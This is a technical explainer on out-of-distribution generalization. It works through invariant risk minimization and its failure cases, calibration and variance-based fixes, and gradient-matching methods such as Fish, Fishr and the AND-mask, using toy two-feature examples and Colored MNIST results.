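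Neither result implies that typical problems are hard. When each spurious feature's correlation with the label changes noticeably between domains and the invariant features' correlations do not, a fast method can measure every correlation in each domain and discard the features whose correlations vary. In the running example, A's correlation with the label is 0.5 in both domains, while S's falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The number of examples needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features. But the method needs the features as separate inputs, whereas a network that receives pixels must learn the features while it looks for the stable ones.

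## Invariant risk minimization on the two-feature problem

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced, learns features and checks their stability in a single training run. The model has two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the input into one or more numbers, and a classifier w, which turns those numbers into a prediction. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total loss, on the condition that w is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain. If Rᵉ is the average loss in domain e, and w∘Φ means applying Φ and then w, the objective is

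minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

such that, for every training domain e, no other classifier w′ gives a lower Rᵉ(w′∘Φ)

Under squared loss, the best classifier outputs the expected label for each value of Φ. One classifier can therefore be best in every domain only if those expected labels match, which is the same test of invariance as before. A passes this test and S fails it. A constant Φ also passes, but its loss is higher than A's, so A minimizes the objective.

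### From the condition to a squared gradient

Checking the condition requires solving a separate training problem in each domain for every candidate Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition, in five steps, with a penalty that takes little computation.

1. They add a penalty to the loss instead of imposing the condition outright. The new objective is Σₑ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λD(w, Φ, e)], where D measures how far w is from optimal in domain e and λ sets the weight of the penalty.
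2. They restrict w to linear classifiers and look for a suitable D. The squared distance between w and the domain's best linear classifier seems natural but behaves badly. In the earlier regression where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, suppose that Φ outputs X1 and c·X2. As c shrinks, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient on c·X2, so this distance grows without limit and then suddenly drops to zero at c = 0, the value that training should find.
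3. They use the equation that the best linear classifier satisfies under squared loss, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], where E is the average over the domain. The squared difference between its two sides changes smoothly with c and is zero exactly when w is optimal.
4. They fix w. Otherwise, training could multiply Φ by a tiny number and divide w by the same number, which would shrink the penalty without changing any prediction. For linear predictors they prove that a single fixed number is enough, so they set w = 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself.
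5. They rewrite the penalty as a gradient. With w = 1 and a single output, the difference in step 3 is E[Φ²] − E[ΦY]. This is the derivative, at w = 1, of half the squared error of the predictor w·Φ. Other losses have such a derivative too, so the penalty also works with log loss.

The result is IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ { Rᵉ(Φ) + λ[d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1]² } over Φ

A domain's derivative is zero when scaling all outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss there. IRMv1 compares each domain's derivative with zero, whereas gradient-matching methods compare the domains' gradients with each other. Setting λ to zero gives pooled training.

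For the toy model, consider predictors of the form uA + vS. Let a be the average of A·Y, which is twice A's agreement rate minus one, and let b be the same quantity for S. In the running example, a is 0.5 in both domains, while b is 1 in domain 1 and 0.2 in domain 2. The derivative in a domain is

u² + v² + 2abuv − au − bv

The best pooled predictor under squared loss has u = 0.35 and v = 0.49. Its derivative is −0.128 in domain 1, where larger outputs would reduce the loss, and +0.128 in domain 2, where smaller outputs would. The invariant predictor, 0.5A, has a derivative of zero in both domains. With the loss defined as half the squared error, the losses in the two domains sum to 0.53 for the pooled predictor and 0.75 for the invariant one. With the penalty included, the invariant predictor has the lower total when λ is above about 6.8.

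### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, where the two features are the shape and color of a handwritten digit. They gave each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0–4 and 1 for the digits 5–9, and flipped it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then colored the digit red or green so that the color matched the final label with probability 0.8 in the first training domain, 0.9 in the second and 0.1 in the test domain. Shape corresponds to A, with an agreement rate of 75% in every domain, and color corresponds to S. A classifier that used only color would be right on 85% of the pooled training images and 10% of the test images.

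| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled training on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

The first three rows are averages over ten runs. IRM closed most of the gap to the grayscale model, which couldn't use color. IRM's accuracy still fell by about four points in the test domain, so it was not fully invariant. The remaining differences between domains were largest at extreme outputs, where there were few examples. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that the sample was too small to correct them.

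The original experiment gave IRM an advantage. According to Kamath and colleagues, it used arbitrary settings for pooled training, but for IRM it used random search and selected the network with the highest minimum accuracy over the two training domains and the test domain. A user without data from the test domain can't select a network this way. When Kamath and colleagues ran both methods 100 times with random settings and squared loss, IRMv1 still had a much lower test loss than pooled training. However, the network with the best IRMv1 objective on the training domains did notably worse in the test domain than always predicting zero. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

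### Where the relaxed method fails

Kamath and colleagues removed the images and solved the two-bit version exactly. They compared pooled training, true IRM and a relaxed IRM, which requires only that the derivative at w = 1 be zero in every domain. IRMv1 approaches the relaxed method as λ grows. All losses below are half the squared error, so always predicting zero has a loss of 0.5.

With the Colored MNIST rates, the relaxed method finds the same predictor as true IRM, 0.5A. Its loss in the reversed domain is 0.375, as given earlier, compared with 0.985 for pooled training.

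They then raised the agreement rate of the invariant feature, A, to 90% and set the spurious feature's rate to 80% in one training domain and 75% in the other. This should be an easier problem because A is now the more accurate feature in both domains.

| Domain | Pooled training | True IRM | Relaxed IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| S agrees 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| S agrees 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
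| S agrees 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The relaxed method does worse in the test domain than pooled training, which it was meant to improve on. Its predictor is 0.625A + 0.331S, while the pooled predictor is about 0.692A + 0.246S, so the relaxed method relies more on the spurious feature. All three predictors choose the label that A indicates, so they have the same accuracy and differ only in confidence.

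The algebra behind this result is short. Kamath and colleagues credit it to Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM. The derivative has to be zero in two domains with the same a but different values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves

v(2au − 1) = 0

Either v = 0 or u = 1/(2a). If v = 0, the original equations give u = 0, the constant predictor, or u = a, the true invariant predictor. If u = 1/(2a), then 2abuv equals bv, the two terms containing b cancel, and what remains is

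v² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²)

This has a nonzero solution only if a² is above 1/2, that is, if the invariant feature agrees with the label more than about 85.4% of the time. In the running example, a is 0.5 and the right-hand side is −0.5, so the only weighted sums that pass are zero and 0.5A. With an agreement rate of 90%, a is 0.8 and there are two extra solutions, v = ±0.331. Log loss has the same problem when the invariant feature agrees more than about 92.3% of the time. For example, with agreement rates of 95% for A and 90% and 80% for S, the relaxed method gives S a weight of 2.04, whereas pooled training would give it log(0.85/0.15), about 1.73.

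### Why the extra solutions pass

A predictor is truly invariant if, for each of its output values, the average label is the same in every domain. The relaxed condition constrains only one number per domain, an average over all outputs, so errors on different outputs can cancel. The table below compares the outputs of the extra solution with the average label in three domains. The cases with A = −1 are the same with the signs reversed.

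| Features | Output | Average label, S agrees 80% | S agrees 75% | S agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = +1, S = +1 | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 | 0 |
| A = +1, S = −1 | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 | 0.976 |

In both training domains, the predictor is slightly too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. Scaling up all outputs would help when the features disagree and hurt by the same amount when they agree, so the derivative is zero. The cancellation is exact even in the last column, where an output of 0.956 corresponds to a coin toss.

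Adding more domains of the same kind doesn't rule out any more predictors, because the derivative is a linear function of S's agreement rate, and a linear function that is zero at two different rates is zero at every rate. (Two domains are also enough for true IRM, by Proposition 5, but there the surviving predictors are the right ones.) The relaxed method then chooses the surviving predictor with the lowest average training loss. With A at 90%, this is the correct one only if S agrees with the label between about 29% and 71% of the time on average. Raising λ makes the result worse here, because it moves the solution smoothly from the pooled predictor to the one that depends more on S.

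Arjovsky and colleagues had warned that a linear condition can give a non-invariant predictor a penalty of zero. They expected the loss term to rule out such predictors in general but left open whether there were exceptions. In this example, the loss term selects such a predictor.

Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on Colored MNIST with the problematic rates. IRMv1 lost its advantage over pooled training, but its test loss was about the same, whereas the exact solution would do worse. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer in a network with separate branches for the digit and the color, especially when color was the invariant feature.

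True IRM can also fail, for a different reason. In another example from the same paper, two features can each be −1, 0 or +1, and the expected label given either feature alone is 0.3 times its value in every domain. Both features are therefore invariant, but the best predictor can't combine them and stay invariant. The first feature is nonzero in two-thirds of examples in every domain, while the second is nonzero more often in some domains than in others. If the second is nonzero unusually often in the training domains, IRM selects it. The predictor is then hardly better than a constant in domains where that feature is almost always zero.

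### Sampling noise

These calculations use exact probabilities instead of samples. Kamath and colleagues took three domains where A agreed with the label 75% of the time and S agreed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Both true and relaxed IRM solve this problem. To imitate a finite sample, they then changed A's rates to 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9%, and shifted S's rates by similar amounts. Sampling errors of half a percentage point are typical with about 7,500 examples per domain.

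With the altered rates, the relaxed method returned the constant zero. For a predictor uA, the derivative is zero only if u = 0 or u = a. Since a is now 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498 in the three domains, only u = 0 works in all of them. IRMv1 penalizes violations of this condition instead of forbidding them. With a small λ, it gave nearly the same predictor on the exact and altered rates, but beyond a certain λ the altered rates abruptly produced the zero predictor. λ therefore has to be large enough to suppress S but not so large that it suppresses A too. The upper limit rises with the sample size.

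### More spurious features than domains

The toy model has a single spurious feature. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a model with many. Each feature is the sum of an average that depends on the label and Gaussian noise. For a given label, the averages of the invariant features are the same in every domain, while those of the spurious features change between domains.

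Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that when the input is a linear mixture of these features and the model is linear, IRM finds the ideal invariant predictor if and only if there are more training domains than spurious features, apart from degenerate cases. IRM can fail with two spurious features and two domains. Suppose that for cows the features average 2 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for camels and a noise variance of 1. Each feature is unstable, but their sum averages 3 for cows in both domains with the same variance, so its best weight is the same in both. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's invariance condition, and because it improves the predictions, IRM's objective favors a predictor that includes it. In a new domain where the averages for cows are −2 and −1, the sum predicts the wrong animal. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that a predictor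 that uses only spurious features can satisfy the condition and be more accurate in training than the ideal one.

The toy model has more domains than spurious features, but this theorem doesn't rule out the relaxed method's extra solutions there. The theorem applies to features made by adding Gaussian noise to averages, while the toy model's features are made by reversing signs.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training and behaves like pooled training elsewhere:

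1. Draw a ball around the average spurious features of each label in each training domain, large enough to contain nearly all of that group's examples.
2. Inside the balls, let the representation output only the invariant features.
3. Outside them, let it output all the features, and give them the weights that pooled training would.

This predictor matches the ideal one on the training data, except on a fraction of examples that shrinks exponentially with the number of spurious features. With 1,000 such features and moderately large balls (ε = 1.5 in the paper's formula), the fraction is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The IRMv1 penalty is then close to zero, and the difference would not show up in any realistic sample. In a domain whose averages are far enough from those of every training domain, nearly every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like one trained on the pooled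 data. If the spurious correlations are also reversed strongly enough, it is wrong on at least about 97.5% of examples.

The theorem proves only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. The construction also requires new examples to lie in regions that the training data barely cover. In the two-bit model, every combination of A and S in the reversed domain already occurs in training, so there is no unseen region where a representation could behave differently. Enforcing the full condition instead of the relaxed one would be enough in this model.

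### Calibration in every domain

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose a way to enforce the full condition. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the patients given a 0.9 probability of illness are ill. If the true figure is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier may be using something that differs between the hospitals, even though the average over both is right.

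Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every training domain is also invariant across them, and that any invariant classifier can be made calibrated by remapping its output values, without increasing its squared error in any domain. Calibration requires each output value to equal the average label of the examples that receive it, whereas the relaxed condition constrains only an average across outputs. The extra solution in the table above is not calibrated, because the examples given its output of 0.294 have average labels of 0.385 and 0.5 in the two domains. Wald and colleagues also report that requiring calibration yields the invariant classifier in one of Kamath and colleagues' scenarios where IRMv1's objective does not.

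A model that always predicts the label's overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated if that frequency is the same in every domain, so the method still needs a loss that rewards accuracy. Wald and colleagues suggest three ways to use calibration: choosing among trained models by their calibration across domains, adjusting a trained model's outputs, and adding a calibration penalty during training. They report success on Colored MNIST and significantly better performance in new domains on four data sets from WILDS, a benchmark for distribution shift.

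Calibration still requires many domains. For linear classifiers with Gaussian features, the calibration theorem guarantees a weight of zero on every spurious feature if the number of domains is more than twice the number of such features and the domains are sufficiently varied. This requirement is stricter than Rosenfeld and colleagues', but the theorem allows the spurious features to have any pattern of variances and correlations in each domain.

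### Comparing the domains directly

The relaxed condition sets E[ΦY] equal to E[Φ²] in each domain under squared loss. This would make E[ΦY] the same in all domains if E[Φ²] were constant, but it usually isn't. Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, identify this as the source of the failure and propose requiring E[ΦY] to be equal across domains directly. For the predictor uA + vS, the quantity is au + bv. In the running example, the requirement becomes

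0.5u + v = 0.5u + 0.2v

The only solution is v = 0, for any u. The terms with u cancel for any a, so the extra solutions never appear. With several spurious features and a linear predictor, the method again needs more domains than spurious features. Unlike IRM, it also assumes that every domain has the same balance of labels and the same distribution of invariant features. It could therefore reject A in the earlier example where 90% of the animals in a new domain were cows.

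Huh and Baidya tested the method, which they call MRI, on a version of Colored MNIST where the digit agrees with the label 90% of the time. Color agrees with the label 100% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other, and 10% in the test domain.

| Method | Test accuracy | Test log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 80% | 0.73 |
| IRMv1, usual penalty | 52% | 0.69 |
| IRMv1, augmented Lagrangian | 91% | 0.47 |
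| MRI, augmented Lagrangian | 90% | 0.29 |
| Training with uninformative color | 94% | 0.24 |

The augmented Lagrangian is an optimization method that tracks how far a condition is from holding, so it doesn't need an extremely large λ. With the usual penalty, IRMv1 often collapsed to predicting zero, which explains the log loss of 0.69, the same as a coin flip. Better optimization fixed the accuracy but left the predictions too dependent on color, a problem visible only in the log loss. Accuracy is a poor measure of invariance here because any weighted sum of the two features that gives A the larger weight always predicts the label A indicates. On two collections of real photographs, including Beery and colleagues' camera-trap images, neither method was significantly better than pooled training.

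### When the invariant feature determines the label

IRM has a separate problem when the spurious feature adds no information about the label beyond what the invariant feature provides. In the four-point data set where A always equals the label, every classifier that gives A more weight than S makes no errors in any training domain, so all of these classifiers satisfy IRM's condition if the loss counts errors, however many domains there are. Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues argue in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that most data sets with human-made labels are of this kind, because people label a picture by the animal, not the background.

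Their remedy is an information bottleneck, which favors the representation that carries the least information among those that predict well. If S agrees with the label 80% of the time, a representation that keeps both features carries about 1.72 bits, while A alone carries 1 bit and predicts just as well, so the bottleneck drops S. The invariance condition is still needed, because a spurious feature can be simpler than the invariant ones. For example, if the label depends on whether two random bits differ, those two bits carry 2 bits of information, while a single spurious bit that tracks the label carries only 1.

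In practice, Ahuja and colleagues penalize the variance of the model's output, which is easier to compute than its information content. The penalty also speeds up the otherwise slow decline of the spurious weight under gradient descent. In one calculation with S agreeing 90% of the time, the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight fell to 0.001 with the penalty, but was still at least 0.09 after the same training time without it.

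The method was tested on the original Colored MNIST and on a variant where color adds no information about the label beyond what the digit provides. The numbers are test accuracies.

| Data | Pooled training | Pooled + bottleneck | IRM | IRM + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Color adds no information | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |

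The invariance penalty accounts for most of the difference in the first row, and the bottleneck accounts for most of the difference in the second, as their theory predicts. They followed the tuning procedure of the 2019 experiment, so the same caution about its settings applies. On the camera-trap photographs, adding the bottleneck to pooled training raised accuracy from 49.8% to 56.4%, while both penalties together gave 54.1%.

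The variance penalty doesn't fix the relaxed method in Kamath and colleagues' example. Any predictor that satisfies the relaxed condition exactly has a loss of (1 − E[Φ²])/2, and for weighted sums of A and S the variance equals E[Φ²]. A larger E[Φ²] therefore lowers the loss but raises the penalty. If the penalty's weight is below 1/2, the solution that depends on S still has the lowest total, and above 1/2 the constant zero does. The true invariant predictor has an E[Φ²] between theirs, so it doesn't have the lowest total in either case. Minimizing the variance subject to a limit on the loss would select it only if the limit is at least 0.18 (its own loss) and below about 0.34 (the training loss of the other extra solution, 0.625A − 0.331S).

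### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Later work has focused on the small number of training domains. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) finds that IRMv1 does not reliably produce invariance and overfits to the few domains available. The paper proposes extrapolating the IRMv1 penalty beyond the training distributions to imitate a more varied set of domains, and reports improvements in small simulations and in models with more parameters than training examples. In the two-bit example, however, extrapolating to other agreement rates for S could not remove the extra solutions, because their penalty is zero at every rate.

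*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) looks for a representation on which a detector of distribution shifts finds no change. Its version of Colored MNIST is a sequence of images in which the color agrees with the label 90% of the time in the first half and 60% in the second. In the test data, they agree 10% of the time. After training, a red copy and a green copy of the same image have almost identical representations, which suggests that the model has learned to ignore color. This checks the representation directly, but one pair of images is only an illustration.

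Researchers also still use the original 2019 penalty. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies IRMv1 to several kinds of shortcuts in text classification and stresses that the method depends on the spurious correlations varying across the training domains. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from changing sources, describes a 2021 case study by Dranker and colleagues on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. In that study, IRM improved little on pooled training, and its performance depended on the sample size and on how common and strong the spurious correlation was.

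## Matching gradients between domains

Gradient matching, an alternative to IRM, favors models whose gradients agree across the training domains. A gradient step that lowers the loss in both domains probably uses a pattern they share, while a step that lowers the loss in one and raises it in the other probably uses a pattern specific to one of them.

In the running example, a logistic model with both weights at zero predicts a probability of one half for every example. Under log loss, the size of the gradient for a feature's weight is then half the average product of the feature and the label. The table lists these sizes. In every case, a larger weight would lower the loss.

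| Weight | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| S | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0500 |

Pooled training follows the average of the gradients in the two domains, which is larger for S, but the product of the gradients is larger for A because a small gradient in either domain keeps the product low. The difference between the two products is small, and it depends on the strength of S as well as its stability. If S agreed with the label more than 62.5% of the time in domain 2, its product would be larger than A's.

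Shi and colleagues turn this idea into a training objective. They add up the products over all weights, which gives the inner product of the two gradients, and minimize

average loss − γ × (G₁ · G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the gradients in the two domains and γ sets the importance of alignment. When they optimize this directly, they use a normalized inner product to keep the gradients from exploding. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

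### How much of S survives

We can work out which predictors have perfectly aligned gradients in the running example. In domain 2, S is right on 60% of examples, and these are distributed exactly like domain 1. If A has weight log 3 and S has weight v, the average gradient over the other 40% is −eᵛ times the gradient in domain 1. Adding the two parts gives

G₂ = (0.6 − 0.4eᵛ) G₁

The gradients point the same way when v is below log 1.5 (about 0.41) and in opposite directions at the pooled optimum, where v is log 4. With any other weight on A, they aren't parallel.

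Perfect alignment therefore doesn't require a weight of zero on S. Among the aligned predictors, the average loss falls as v rises, so a very large γ leads toward weights of log 3 on A and log 1.5 on S. This is the bounded predictor from the discussion of limited shifts, which follows A whenever the two features conflict. Gradient matching keeps as much weight on S as helps in both domains. If S were right 80% of the time in domain 2, the limit on its weight would rise to log 4, and the predictor would follow S in conflicts.

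### The Fish algorithm

The derivative of an inner product of gradients involves second derivatives of the loss, which are expensive to compute in a large network. Shi and colleagues avoid them with an algorithm called Fish, which repeats three steps:

1. Copy the model's current weights.
2. Go through the domains in random order. For each, draw a batch of examples and take an ordinary gradient step of size α on the copy.
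3. Move the original weights a fraction ε of the way toward the copy.

The inner steps in the second stage produce the alignment because each one starts from the copy's weights after the previous domain's step. Suppose that α is 1 and domain 1 comes first. After its step, the copy's weights are 0.25 for A and 0.50 for S. The step on domain 2 would have added 0.10 to the weight of S if it had started from zero weights. Instead it subtracts 0.03, because 0.50 is already too high for domain 2, while still adding 0.18 to the weight of A.

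Averaged over both orders, the expected change in the copy is

−α(G₁ + G₂) + (α²/2) × [derivative of G₁ · G₂]

plus smaller terms. The first part is ordinary pooled training, and the second increases the inner product. With α = 1, the copy gains about 0.43 on A and 0.51 on S, compared with 0.50 and 0.60 if both gradients came from the starting point. One round of Fish therefore still raises S more than A. The correction is also proportional to α², so it becomes negligible beside the ordinary step when α is small.

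Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, question whether Fish achieves its aim. On Colored MNIST and PACS, a collection of photographs and artworks, they found that Fish's update direction fluctuated from domain to domain and that the domains' gradients were less correlated than in pooled training. They attribute this to Fish's sequential inner steps. Their alternative trains a separate copy of the model on each domain from the same starting point, then combines the resulting changes with learned weights, keeping the combined update close to the plain average.

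### Shortcuts that combine across domains

The running example has one spurious feature, and comparing its agreement rates is enough to identify it. Shi and colleagues built a harder problem with four binary features, f1 to f4, two training domains, and a test domain.

| Share of data | Label | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | all off | all off | all off |
| 40% | 1 | f1 and f2 on | f1 and f3 on | f1 and f4 on |
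| 10% | 1 in 30% of cases, otherwise 0 | f1 on | f1 on | f1 on |

A rule that predicts 1 whenever f1 is on is wrong only in the last row, on the 70% of cases with label 0. These are 7% of the data, so the rule is 93% accurate in every domain. In domain 1, a rule that predicts 1 whenever f2 is on is wrong only on the other 30% of that row, so it is 97% accurate. In any other domain f2 is always off, so this rule always predicts 0. It is wrong on the whole middle row, which is 40% of the data, as well as the same 3% in the last row, and its accuracy falls to 57%.

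The features f2 and f3 are each easy to reject alone, but the rule "f2 or f3" is not. It is 97% accurate in both training domains, so choosing by accuracy in the worst training domain selects it over f1. In both domains, all labels are 1 when either feature is on, and 5% are 1 when both are off. Because these rates match, a test for change between domains does not reject the rule, which also satisfies the IRM condition. In the test domain, however, both features are always off and 43% of the labels are 1.

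More training domains of this kind would not help, because each would add its own shortcut. A rule that includes all the shortcuts would still score 97% in every training domain.

Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, later repeated the experiment with their own method, which matches the variance of gradients.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Weights of f1, f2, f3 |
|---|---|---|---|
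| Pooled training | 97% | 57% | 2.8, 3.3, 3.3 |
| Direct gradient matching | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Fish | 93% | 93% | 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Fishr | 93% | 93% | 2.0, 1.2, 1.2 |

The published weights are rounded too coarsely to recompute the accuracies. The weight of f4 is zero in every row because f4 is never on in training, so the model gives the test domain's positive examples the same output as an input with only f1 on. The result depends entirely on how the model labels such an input. Labeling it 0 gives 97% accuracy in training and 57% in the test domain, and labeling it 1 gives 93% in both.

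### The preference behind the result

The gradients at zero weights show what sets f1 apart.

| Weight | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.0324 |
| f2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| f3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |

A feature that is always off in a domain has no gradient there, so f2 and f3 contribute nothing to the inner product. Gradient matching favors rules whose every part can be learned in each domain separately. The rule "f2 or f3" does not qualify, even though it predicts equally well in both domains, because f2 can be learned in only one domain and f3 only in the other.

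Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, call such rules patchwork solutions. Their example is two second-hand books of chess puzzles, one with solutions marked by red arrows and the other with solutions written in by hand. A reader can solve every puzzle by following the arrows and the notes, but only learning chess helps with a third book. Someone with only the first book would not learn to use the notes.

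They also define a score for this kind of inconsistency. It measures how far the loss in one domain can move from its original value when we change a trained model's weights in ways that leave the loss in another domain almost the same. For the rule "f2 or f3", removing the weight on f3 has no effect in domain 1 but lowers accuracy in domain 2 from 97% to 57%. With a rule based on f1 alone, the loss can't change in one domain and stay the same in the other, since any change to the weight has the same effect in both.

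This preference depends on how the model represents its inputs. If "f2 or f3" were a single input, its gradient would be 0.20 in both domains, and the product of the two gradients would be 0.04, higher than that of f1. A hidden unit in a network can compute this combination. The weights into that unit would still have one-sided gradients, but the weight out of it would not, so a method that compares gradients only in the last layer could miss the patchwork.

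The choice of alignment measure also matters. Another method, IGA, penalizes the variance of the gradients across domains. Shi and colleagues point out that IGA is identical to pooled training when the pooled solution is optimal in every training domain, because all the gradients are then zero and so is their variance. The inner product of the gradients is also zero at that solution, but Shi and colleagues' objective rewards a positive value, so it favors a model whose gradients are nonzero and point in similar directions across domains.

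The four-feature result is weaker evidence for alignment than it seems, because stopping pooled training early would also produce it. The first step of pooled training from zero changes the weights of f1, f2 and f3 in the ratio 0.18 to 0.10 to 0.10, and the bias (the constant in the score) by −0.07 on the same scale. An input with only f1 on then has a positive score, so the model is already 93% accurate in all three domains. Pooled training learns the shortcuts later, as it reduces the loss further. The weights from gradient matching are small and have nearly the same ratio as in that first step.

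A second experiment by Shi and colleagues avoids this problem, because every method fits the training data perfectly. The task is to tell squares from ovals. Each training domain has its own pair of colors, one for each shape, so a model can memorize the colors instead of learning the shapes. In the test data, the colors are assigned at random. With 10 domains, Fish classified 100% of test images correctly, while pooled training classified 50% correctly, no better than guessing. Pooled training reached 95% only with 40 or more domains, when there were many more colors to memorize.

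Two controls show that the grouping of the examples matters. When the researchers filled the inner batches at random instead of by domain, test accuracy with 10 domains fell to 50%. Reptile, an earlier algorithm with the same structure, takes all the inner steps of a round in a single domain. Its test accuracy was also 50%, regardless of the number of domains.

### The AND-mask

Parascandolo and colleagues compare averaging gradients to a logical OR, because a pattern from any one domain can change the model. To get a logical AND, they start with the geometric mean, which is large only if the gradient is large in every domain. In the running example, it is 0.25 for A and 0.22 for S. But the geometric mean has no meaning when the gradients' signs differ between domains, and common optimizers rescale each component anyway, so Parascandolo and colleagues use a simpler rule that checks only the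 signs.

For each weight, the AND-mask sums the signs of the gradients across the d domains. If the absolute value of this sum is at least τd, where the threshold τ is between 0 and 1, the average gradient updates the weight. Otherwise the weight stays the same. With two domains and τ = 1, the weight changes only if both gradients have the same sign.

This solves the four-feature problem. The gradient of f2 is zero in domain 2 and that of f3 is zero in domain 1, so both weights stay at zero and the model learns only from f1. A threshold of 0.5 or less would let the model learn both shortcuts.

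In the running example, the mask removes nothing at first, because each feature's gradient has the same sign in both domains. S still has the larger average gradient, 0.30 compared with 0.25 for A. The mask acts only once the weight of S is too high for domain 2 and the gradients for S have opposite signs in the two domains. If training starts from zero weights and takes small steps, the weights stop at about 0.93 for A and 0.39 for S. This is close to the result of gradient matching, and the classifier again follows A whenever the two features disagree.

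The mask is more selective with more domains. If a gradient's sign is random in each domain, two domains agree half the time, but ten agree only once in 512. Parascandolo and colleagues tested the mask with 32 training domains. The invariant feature was a point's position on one of two interleaved spirals, which is hard to learn, and each domain also had a simple shortcut in 32 other dimensions. A single straight boundary could separate the classes in all the domains, although training on one domain would not have found it. The AND-mask was the only method with perfect test accuracy. Pooled training needed 1,024 domains to learn the spirals.

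The main practical problem is that training can get stuck in dead zones, where the gradient signs disagree for so many weights that the model stops improving. *SAND-mask* (2021) replaces the all-or-nothing rule with a multiplier that also depends on how similar the gradients are in size. At the start of the running example, this multiplier would favor A, whose gradients are equal, over S, whose gradients differ by a factor of five.

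### Matching variances with Fishr

An average gradient doesn't show how much the gradients of individual examples vary. Fishr computes a gradient for each example, takes the variance within each domain, and penalizes differences between the domains' variances. At zero weights in the running example, the variance for A is 0.1875 in both domains. For S it is 0 in domain 1, where every example has the same gradient, and 0.24 in domain 2.

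A variant of Fishr uses the average squared gradient instead of the variance, and it removes S completely in the running example. Because A and S are always +1 or −1, the square of an example's gradient equals the squared error of its predicted probability. The penalty therefore compares the domains' average squared errors. Any positive weight on S lowers the error when S is right and raises it when S is wrong. S is right more often in domain 1, so a positive weight makes the average error lower there than in domain 2, and a negative weight makes it higher. The averages match only when the weight of S is zero.

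With the four features, the gradients on the weights of f2 and f3 shrink toward zero in both domains as those weights grow, so the penalty also approaches zero. The pooled rule, "f2 or f3", already has the lowest possible loss, so fully minimizing the objective would lead back to it. The 93% that Ramé and colleagues report must therefore depend on where training stopped.

On Colored MNIST, Fishr reached 71.2% test accuracy, compared with 65.6% for IRM and 14.0% for pooled training. Ramé and colleagues used the settings from the original IRM experiment without adjusting them for Fishr, so the earlier caution about those settings applies.

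### When the preference misleads

A feature that appears in only one domain may still be sound evidence. Suppose the two domains are product reviews in English and in French, f2 and f3 are words of praise in each language, and f1 is an exclamation mark. A classifier for both languages needs both words, so "f2 or f3" is a sensible rule. Gradient matching would reject this rule and lose four points of accuracy. If a fraction q of future domains use a new language, the rule's expected accuracy is 97 − 40q percent, so f1 is the better choice only when q is above 10%.

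Theory is of limited help with this choice. In *Moment Alignment*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) present IRM, gradient matching and second-derivative matching as cases of one principle, and prove that aligning derivatives tightens a bound on the loss in a new domain. This bound, like a similar one by Do and colleagues, assumes that the new domain is a mixture of the training domains. In the four-feature example, "f2 or f3" would still score 97% in any mixture of the first two domains. The test domain, where f4 is on, is not such a mixture, so these bounds can't explain why gradient matching succeeds there.

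An invariant feature can also have unequal gradients. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) prove in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* that gradients are equal across domains if the model and all models with nearly the same weights ignore the spurious factors. The proof requires the invariant factors to have the same distribution in every domain. If f1 were on more often in one domain than in the other, its gradients would differ in size even though its relation to the label was the same in both.

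Even when the distribution is the same, a predictor that uses only A doesn't meet the condition in the running example, because a slight change to its weights would make it use S too. With a weight of log 3 on A and zero on S, the gradient on S is 0.375 in domain 1 and 0.075 in domain 2. The two gradients are perfectly aligned, and both point toward using S.

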